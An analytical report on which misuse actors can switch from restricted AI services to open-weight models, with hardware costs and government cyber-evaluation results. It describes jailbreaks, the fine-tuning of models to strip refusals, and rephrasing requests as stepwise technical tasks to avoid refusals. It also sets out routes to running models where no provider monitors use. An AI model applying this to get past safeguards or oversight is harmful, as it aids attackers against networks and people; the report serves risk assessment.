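# Which misuse actors can replace restricted AI services with open models

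## Restricted services, open models and the kinds of misuse actor

Some companies that build large AI models keep them on their own servers and let customers use them through a website or a programming interface. Others publish their models for anyone to download. A company that hosts its model can turn away a person who wants help breaking into a hospital's network or growing a pathogen, but it loses that ability, at once or before long, if it publishes the model. Whether that person can switch to a downloaded model depends on what they know, what they own and what they are trying to do. Such people range from amateurs with a laptop to intelligence services.

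### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or approved partners, whereas anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, sets out a finer scale. It runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include the training data and code. The developers of most models that people call "open source" publish the weights and little else. For misuse, the step that matters is making the weights downloadable.

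A developer that runs its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and reserve the strongest version for vetted customers. These measures are called safeguards, and a closed model that comes with them is a restricted service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses most of them. In June 2026 it launched Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group and Fable 5, a version with guardrails, for everyone else (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). By October, its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work, and professionals who wanted fewer blocks could apply for one of three tiers of access (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*).

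The operator of a service can also repair it after a failure. That summer someone found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, for Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix reached every user because no user had a copy of the old version.

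A developer loses most of these powers once it publishes the model's weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists rate limits, access controls, watermarks and monitoring among the measures that users escape by running the model themselves. The developer can no longer ban anyone, update the filters or switch the system off. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a real obstacle for many casual misusers. However, a motivated person can find the files elsewhere.

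A published model initially keeps the refusals trained into its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can produce a stripped model by training it further until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) rates this among the most durable defences available, but adds that a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

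The distinction between closed and open-weight models is not always clear in practice. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples, and researchers have used this to remove protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that removing them is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Developers often restrict access to open-weight models at first. The Chinese developer Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through a programming interface, and published the weights last. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company that can monitor what they do. Security researchers are concerned instead with self-hosting, which means running the model on hardware one owns or rents, with no model provider monitoring its use.

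### The actors

Three classes of misuse actor recur in the literature under various names. A low-skill opportunist is a person with little technical training, little money and no organisation. An organised criminal group has several members with divided roles, a steady income and some technical staff or suppliers. A state-backed actor is a government unit, or a contractor or group working for one. De Gregorio uses nearly the same three classes. The lone professional, who is technically skilled but works alone, fits none of them and needs a separate class. So does the intermediary, who sets up a model or tool and sells its use to less skilled buyers.

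A much-borrowed scale for the means of such actors comes from the US research institute RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on how to stop thieves from copying closed models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce its five tiers:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
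| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
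| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The tiers rank operations rather than actors, so one actor can appear in several. A capable hacker group belongs in tier 2 when it attacks whichever targets are vulnerable and in tier 3 when it concentrates on one victim. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and their titles only as examples. It also acknowledges that tier 3 is varied, since it includes crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees.

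A more serious problem with using the scale to judge who can switch models is that it has only one dimension. Each tier is defined to include everything the tiers below it can do, so money, staff and skill all rise together, but in practice they often don't. A biologist may know a great deal about viruses but nothing about running a language model, and a fraud gang may have money but no programmer.

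*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) profiles misuse actors by six attributes, and an actor can score high on one and low on another. The taxonomy is a master's project at Tsinghua University and draws on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime.

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, and it matters most for the use of open models. A "basic" actor types prompts into an existing interface. An "intermediate" actor can run a model on a machine they control. An "advanced" actor builds tools and automated workflows around the model, an "expert" changes its weights, and a "pioneer" does what the field did not think possible. An actor therefore needs intermediate skill to self-host a model and expert skill to remove its safeguards, but an intermediate actor can download and run a model whose safeguards someone else has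 removed.

Prior domain knowledge covers what the actor already knows about the harmful field, such as biology or network intrusion, and runs from "uninformed" to "authoritative". Organisational capacity runs from one person, or a cluster of up to four, to an institution of a hundred or more. Operational infrastructure runs from what the public can buy or download to restricted resources that belong to someone else, such as a university laboratory, then to the actor's own facilities, and finally to large-scale sites. The thresholds for financial capacity are $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Time horizon runs from under a day to more than six months.

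Zhang calibrates the money scale against known cases. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Zhang admits that there is little data for the top of the scale.

The four kinds of actor fit the two schemes roughly as follows. Neither RAND nor Zhang includes such a table, and other placements are defensible.

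| | Low-skill opportunist | Lone professional | Organised criminal group | State-backed actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND tier | 1 | 2 | 3, or 2 for untargeted attacks | 4 or 5; some contractors 3 |
| Skill with AI models | Basic | Intermediate to expert | Intermediate to expert | Advanced to pioneer |
| Domain knowledge | Little or none | Can work unaided | Some expertise, or hired expertise | Expert |
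| Organisation | Alone | Alone | A few people to several dozen | Dozens to thousands |
| Infrastructure | Public | Public, plus personal tools | Own or rented | Own, often large-scale |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $1 million, sometimes more | Over $1 million |
| Time | Hours or days | Weeks | Days to months | Months to years |

Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked Tokyo with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, a budget on the scale of a state's. A small cell of extremists may have almost no money or equipment but plenty of patience and technical knowledge. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put organised crime groups in the same band as capable states and companies that sell to states, which makes sense for hacking but very little sense for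 biology.

One of Zhang's worked examples describes a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, under $1,000 and several months to spend. Zhang rates this person's AI skill as "intermediate", which means able to run a model independently. But the description gives the researcher minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces, which sounds like "basic", one level lower. The discrepancy is trivial for most purposes, but it matters once a closed service has refused to help, because the level determines whether the researcher can set up an open model alone.

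### What it takes to switch

Substitution means getting from an open-weight model what an actor would otherwise have sought from a restricted service. It is possible only if the open model is good enough for the actor's task, the actor can pay for it, and either the actor or a supplier has the skill to set it up and use it.

An actor can meet two of these requirements and still fail the third. A fraudster can write fluent phishing emails with a modest model that is cheap to run, but may not know how to install one. A freelance hacker may know how to remove the safeguards from the largest open model but lack the machines to run it. A military cyber unit has the machines and the engineers, but may still find that no open model can do what the best closed one can, since open models trail by some months. The answer also depends on the task. An open model might serve a gang well for writing ransom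 notes but poorly for discovering unknown software flaws. The requirements also conflict, because a smaller model is cheaper and easier to run but usually weaker.

Intermediaries can supply skill that a buyer lacks. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, expected skilled criminals to sell AI-enabled tools "as a service" and so to improve novices' capabilities, though from a low base. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and post the result for ordinary users to download. They also hold that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. These two claims are compatible, because a posted copy spares the next user the work of stripping the model but needs as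 much hardware as the original. An ordinary user can therefore use a stripped model only if it is small or if someone rents out access to a running copy.

Misuse actors also have alternatives to open models. A person refused by a restricted service can try a jailbreak, buy a stolen account, or lie to get through a vetting programme. These methods can give access to a stronger model and need no hardware, but the provider can watch the user and close the account at any time. An open model gives weaker help that nobody can cut off. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to focus on getting around the safeguards on available models, which suggests that for some of them an open model is the second choice. An actor could also steal a closed model's weights and use the stronger model privately. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, public case of such theft as of December 2025,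 although RAND had already counted at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly.

Restrictions can stop many people from misusing AI without lowering the risk of catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on a national scale. Blocking a single microbiologist may reduce that risk when blocking ten thousand petty fraudsters might not. The actors of concern in AI companies' safety frameworks range from novices to states. The risk from each depends heavily on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available means, such as web search. Zhang points out that a model fills gaps in knowledge for untrained people but works more like a collaborator for experts. A novice may therefore gain the most from a model and still be far from a working weapon, while a microbiologist gains less but has less left to do.

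## What it takes to run an open model: hardware, money and skill

Someone turned away by a restricted service can use an open-weight model in five ways: open an account with the model's developer, use another company that hosts the model, run a small model on a home computer, rent graphics processors in a data centre, or buy a cluster of them. The first two cost little and take almost no skill, but a company handles every request. Self-hosting avoids this, and its cost depends mostly on the size of the model.

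### Using a hosted copy

Developers who publish a model's weights often also sell access to the model. They charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, with separate rates for text the model reads and text it writes. Z.AI charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from mid-2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It also sells coding subscriptions for $12.60 to $112 a month. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for it, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics processors, reports the same prices through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosting companies.

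A heavy user might have a model read 100 million tokens in a month and write 10 million. US and British government evaluators allowed Kimi K3 roughly that many for a single attempt at a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network, according to TechInformed. At the developers' rates, that month of use would cost $184 with GLM-5.2 and $450 with Kimi K3. The actual Kimi K3 bill would probably be lower, because its developer, Moonshot, charges a tenth of the usual rate for text the model has already processed. Someone who wants a few dozen phishing emails would spend less than a dollar.

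The developer's own service may not refuse much. The evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking, so a hacker might not need a copy with the safeguards removed. The drawback is that Moonshot or a third-party host can see the hacker's requests, and a marketplace adds one more company that handles the traffic. These companies may not monitor what they can see, though, and a host may add strict filters or none. Moonshot's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which gives it a little influence over them, but TechInformed notes that this condition does not apply to anyone who runs the model purely for internal use.

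### How much memory a model needs

Anyone who wants to self-host a model must fit its weights into memory. The minimum memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes each one occupies. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, and users can compress it to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 30 billion parameters occupies 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at four bits. The compressed version fits on one 24 GB gaming graphics card and leaves 9 GB for working memory, which includes the record of the conversation so far. That record grows with the text, so longer tasks need more memory.

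Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each and the rest at 16 bits, so the files come to about 1.56 TB, according to *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a post on Hugging Face, and Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). Holding them takes at least 20 cards with 80 GB each, the capacity of Nvidia's widely rented H100, before any working memory. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, should need the same hardware, since Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training.

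GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3. Z.AI's page *GLM-5* gives 744 billion, and the Hugging Face listing *GLM-5.2* gives 753 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 1,507 GB, almost as much as Kimi K3. FriendliAI's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, a copy that stores most of the parameters at four bits, takes up only 410 GB and fits on six cards. In FriendliAI's tests, the copy scored about one point lower on average across five benchmarks, with no loss on graduate-level science questions and a 2.2-point loss on school arithmetic.

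Those benchmarks probably understate how much compression degrades the model. Both versions scored 69.7% on the science questions, whereas Moonshot's comparison table in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists GLM-5.2 at 91.2% on the same test at its highest reasoning effort. So FriendliAI evidently did not have the model reason at length, and small errors could add up over a task with hundreds of steps. Still, for most purposes, needing thirteen fewer cards is worth losing about a point. Kimi K3 offers no similar saving, because Moonshot trained it to work at four bits and 1.56 TB is already the compressed size.

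### A small model at home

The owner of a suitable gaming card pays only for electricity, about $10 a month if the computer draws half a kilowatt for four hours a day. Someone without a card can rent one. The price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed a 24 GB card, the RTX 3090, at $0.17 an hour on 3 December 2026. At that rate, the same four hours a day costs $20 a month, and running the card round the clock costs $124. No company sees the prompts when the model runs on a home computer, and the site that supplied the weights has at most a record of the download.

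This route takes a little skill. Hugging Face's pages show a one-line command that downloads a model and starts it. Running a model this way is "intermediate" on Zhang's scale, a level that a patient beginner could reach in an afternoon. The pages for Kimi K3 show the same kind of command, but it only works on a machine with at least 1.56 TB of memory. Limited hardware keeps home users on small models much more than limited knowledge does.

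*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, another post on Hugging Face, proposes running a large model on a second-hand server full of ordinary memory chips instead of a cluster that costs $100,000 or more. The proposal relies on Kimi K3 using only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. Those parameters still take up about 52 GB, which the processor must read from memory again for each token it writes, and the memory in such a server can deliver at most roughly 410 GB a second. This limits the server to about eight tokens a second, perhaps somewhat more if a graphics card takes on part of the load. At eight tokens a second, a million tokens take 35 hours. That is tolerable for a few questions but too slow for having the model work through a long task by itself.

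### Renting graphics processors

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of one H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. Nvidia's newer cards cost far more, at $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. Other measures of the H100 price are similar. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of completed rentals in mid-October and $3.53 for the median advertised price. Estimates for the H200 differ much more. Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) lists it at $3.62 in October, little more than half the late-November figure, so the H100 is the safer basis for an estimate.

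A month has 730 hours, and servers for these cards usually hold eight. At $2.95 per card the bills are as follows:

| Model | Size of weights | Fewest 80 GB cards | Cards in whole servers | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, compressed | 410 GB | 6 | 8 | $23.60 | $17,200 |
| GLM-5.2, full precision | 1,507 GB | 19 | 24 | $70.80 | $51,700 |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | 1,560 GB | 20 | 24 | $70.80 | $51,700 |

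A comfortable set-up for Kimi K3 costs more than this. According to Thunder Compute, H100s can load the model but have to convert its four-bit weights as they run, a step that newer cards don't need. One server with eight B300s, the type that Hugging Face lists as compatible, would rent for about $63,400 a month. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for a production service, and 64 H100s would cost $138,000 a month. GLM-5.2 can be run for less. At Mills's list price of $1.35 an hour for the older A100, which also comes with 80 GB, eight cards cost about $7,900 a month.

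A single operation also costs less than the monthly bills suggest, because customers can rent by the hour. RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could rent the GLM-5.2 server for 42 hours. RAND's lone professional, with $10,000, could rent 24 H100s for almost six days, long enough for many attempts at an intrusion. A skilled individual can therefore afford to use the largest open models for short periods, but not every day.

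The skill required rises with the number of servers. Anyone who already administers servers can probably run GLM-5.2 on one. Running Kimi K3 on H100s requires splitting the model across three servers and coordinating them, which is closer to Zhang's "advanced" level. Ready-made software handles much of this, and Moonshot recommends three such programs, but someone still has to diagnose faults while the hardware costs $71 an hour.

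A rental company knows who its customer is, or at least who pays, which machines they rent and for how long. It doesn't normally read the prompts, because the model runs inside the customer's own software. An unknown customer who asks for 24 linked H100s is more conspicuous than one who rents a gaming card. Some criminals avoid paying and leaving rental records by hijacking other people's computing power.

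The supply of GPUs has also been erratic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while hourly capacity of every type sold out. By late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was reporting a sudden oversupply. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that over the whole year rents still rose while token prices plunged, which it attributes to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This is modestly good for limiting misuse, because hosted models, whose use a company can monitor, became cheaper, while renting hardware to run a model privately became more expensive.

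### Buying a cluster

A single H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts a server with eight of them at $200,000 to $320,000, with delivery taking 6 to 12 months. Both companies rent out processors, so they have a reason to make buying look unattractive. But GMI Cloud's range may be too low, because it equals eight times the company's price for one card and leaves nothing for the rest of the server.

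At those prices, one server for the compressed GLM-5.2 costs $5,600 to $8,900 a month spread over three years, before electricity and staff. Three servers for Kimi K3 cost $600,000 to $960,000 outright, or $17,000 to $27,000 a month. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after 12 to 19 months of continuous use. Few criminal operations plan that far ahead or can count on keeping their premises that long. A military or intelligence unit can do both, and it may already own suitable machines.

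Outsiders can see the purchase of a cluster, but not how its owner uses it. Governments restrict these purchases in some places. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips.

### Why a large model suits many users

Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them, along with some shared parts, for each token. The choice of experts changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to sit in memory. A lone user therefore has to rent enough hardware to hold the whole model, even though each token uses fewer than 4% of its parameters.

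The processors are also idle much of the time. To write a token for one person, they repeatedly fetch weights from memory and do a fairly small calculation with them, and the fetching takes longer than the calculating. If several people's requests arrive together, the processors can apply the same fetched weights to all of them, and the extra requests add little time. A hosting company with thousands of customers keeps its processors busy this way, which is how it can sell Kimi K3 for a few dollars per million tokens.

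The cheapest Kimi K3 set-up in the table costs as much per month as 115 heavy users would pay Moonshot at $450 each. For GLM-5.2 the number is 94. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has said that Kimi K3 costs hackers too much, and these figures support that for a hacker who rents alone.

A group of ten sharing 24 H100s would pay about $5,200 a month each, which is still a lot for work that a $450 account would do. A seller with 200 customers who use the model lightly and at different times could cover the rent by charging each about $260 a month for Kimi K3, or about $86 for GLM-5.2, which is less than Z.AI's most expensive coding subscription. Actual prices would be higher, because this estimate leaves out the seller's labour, the spare capacity needed at busy hours and the risk of arrest. It still suggests that large stripped models, if criminals use them at all, will tend to reach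 most users as a paid service. Those users would lose the privacy of running a model themselves, since the seller can read everything they type, and so can the police if they seize the servers.

### Downloading a stripped model and making one

Downloading a copy of a model with its safeguards stripped out is no harder than downloading the original. Making one is "expert" work on Zhang's scale and requires hardware that can hold the model, usually with room to spare. The computing needed to strip a model with 70 billion parameters has cost less than $200, and the model then refused about 1% of harmful requests. Larger models are harder to strip, but someone has done it with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and is a predecessor of K3.

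Few people need to do this work, because ready-made copies are plentiful. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had offered more than 6,500 stripped models in July. The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, because Hugging Face lists each compressed version separately, as it does for GLM-5.2, and several people may strip the same original. The exact number hardly matters to a would-be user, who needs only one model that fits their graphics card and does what they want.

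Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use such files. The two official versions of GLM-5.2 show 2.73 million and 1.69 million downloads, far more than the number of people who could own or rent the hardware to run it. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, which presumably inflates the counts for stripped models too.

Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. Some copies lose measurable ability and others lose little, and the effect is least certain for the largest models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, nobody outside the company knew how much ability it would keep once its refusals were removed. Home users often start with a small model and lose further ability by compressing it. Benchmark scores for the original model may therefore overstate what an offender's copy can do, and an offender without expertise may not notice that the answers have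 become worse.

### Which actors can take which route

The table combines these costs with the budgets and skills of the four kinds of actor. It covers only whether an actor can get a model running without an intermediary, not whether the model is good enough for the task.

| Route and monthly cost | Skill needed; who can see the use | Low-skill opportunist | Lone professional | Organised criminal group | State-backed actor |
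|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service: under $1 to $450 | Basic; the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a company sees its requests |
| Third-party host: about the same | Basic; the host, and any marketplace in between | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same exposure |
| Small model at home: about $10 in electricity, plus the card | Low intermediate; nobody | With patience and a suitable card | Easily | Easily | Easily |
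| Rented processors for GLM-5.2: $17,200, or $24 an hour | Intermediate; the rental company sees the customer but not normally the prompts | No | For hours or days at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Rented processors for Kimi K3: $51,700 or more, or $71 an hour | Advanced; as above | No | For a few days, with the right skills | Yes, but expensive unless it sells access | Yes |
| Owned cluster: $200,000 to $960,000 at the outset | Advanced; nobody, though the seller knows of the purchase | No | No | Affordable for the richest, seldom worthwhile | Yes |

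## How much weaker open models are, and who can manage with them

An actor who gets an open model running still needs it to be capable enough for the task. Most of the relevant tests cover hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, and far fewer cover biology and chemistry. In nearly all of these tests, the best open models perform about as well as closed models from several months earlier. How much an actor loses by switching to an open model depends on the task and on how much of it the actor could do unaided.

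### A gap of four to seven months

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the gap by finding a closed model that performs as well as a given open one and counting the months between their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put open models four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

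Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on websites, which UK AISI grades by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

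The rest of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models even at release. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing in a long task.

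The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though more attempts don't help with a step that the model never completes. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An actor whose task an open model can do therefore has a reason to prefer it even if no service has refused to help.

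UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. An attacker could get more out of a model by building better tools around it or training it further, but this takes skill, so it would mostly help attackers who are already skilled.

### What the gap meant for hacking in mid-2026

A lag of a few months meant a large difference in ability, because closed models had improved so much in the spring of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart, measured this difference with ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the patch for each. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that turns the flaw into an attack. Its score is the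 share of milestones it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shown to selected partners in April. On graduate-level science questions, all four models scored between 91% and 96%. General benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to how well a model can attack software.

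Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 did somewhat better a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not reach the last milestone, full control over what the machine runs, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5.

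K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker, since ten attempts at Moonshot's prices would cost at most about $4,500, and probably much less. On a real network, however, the nine failures would probably have set off alarms. The range has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for conspicuous activity, and its builders included a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

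The comparison also overstates how useful the closed models are to ordinary users, because the evaluators switched off the US models' filters to measure their full capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that ordinary users can hardly reach those capabilities through public interfaces. The gap therefore shows what a vetted customer, or someone with a reliable jailbreak, would lose by moving to K3. Someone the service refuses loses much less and may even gain.

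Open models also refuse some requests, but users can avoid most refusals by phrasing their requests well. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI had it build exploits step by step as a technical task. A professional would be more likely than a beginner to phrase requests this way.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Within months, open models reached the level that Mythos Preview set in April. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's and close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. A difference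 of two or three points means little because laboratories run the test differently, and even CAISI's own two figures for GLM-5.2 differ, at 21.4% and 24%.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in this contrast. The security firm Irregular, which has less of an interest, also found a marked improvement. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled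 tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 is also less than half the size of GLM-5.2, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A copy compressed in the same way as FriendliAI's GLM-5.2 would take up about 175 GB and fit on three rented H100 cards instead of six, so a lone professional could run a model that is much better at hacking for about half the money.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, with its weights in early November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares it with the model that Anthropic had released to a restricted group in June. The institute had built three new ranges with stronger defences, which Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes in detail:

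| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, 23 steps | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced, 23 steps | Outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website; other machines patched | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; step 21 at best |
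| Zero Energy | No planted path and no known weakness | Failed all 12 | Failed all 12 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. Kimi's three successes on the first range are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's two with 3% to 56%. The results rule out a gap as large as the one between K3 and the best closed models in July. An open model also got past ordinary antivirus software, which The Last Ones did not have, although these ranges still had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

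A successful run cost about $42 in fees. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version, or more if failures tend to run longer. Kimi refused no requests, and the testers used it through an ordinary API, without a jailbreak or any change to the model.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag is roughly what it was in July. Closed models have improved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. Faisal says the institute expects open models to reach that level during 2027.

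### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

K3.1 Pro did this well even though Moonshot had deliberately made the tested version worse at hacking. Maier says the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the training tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

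Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must gain full control within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts removed about a sixth of the gain from the new round of training. These targets are much easier than Chrome's V8, where K3 scored 0 of 41, so the 81% does not mean that K3.1 Pro can break into most browsers.

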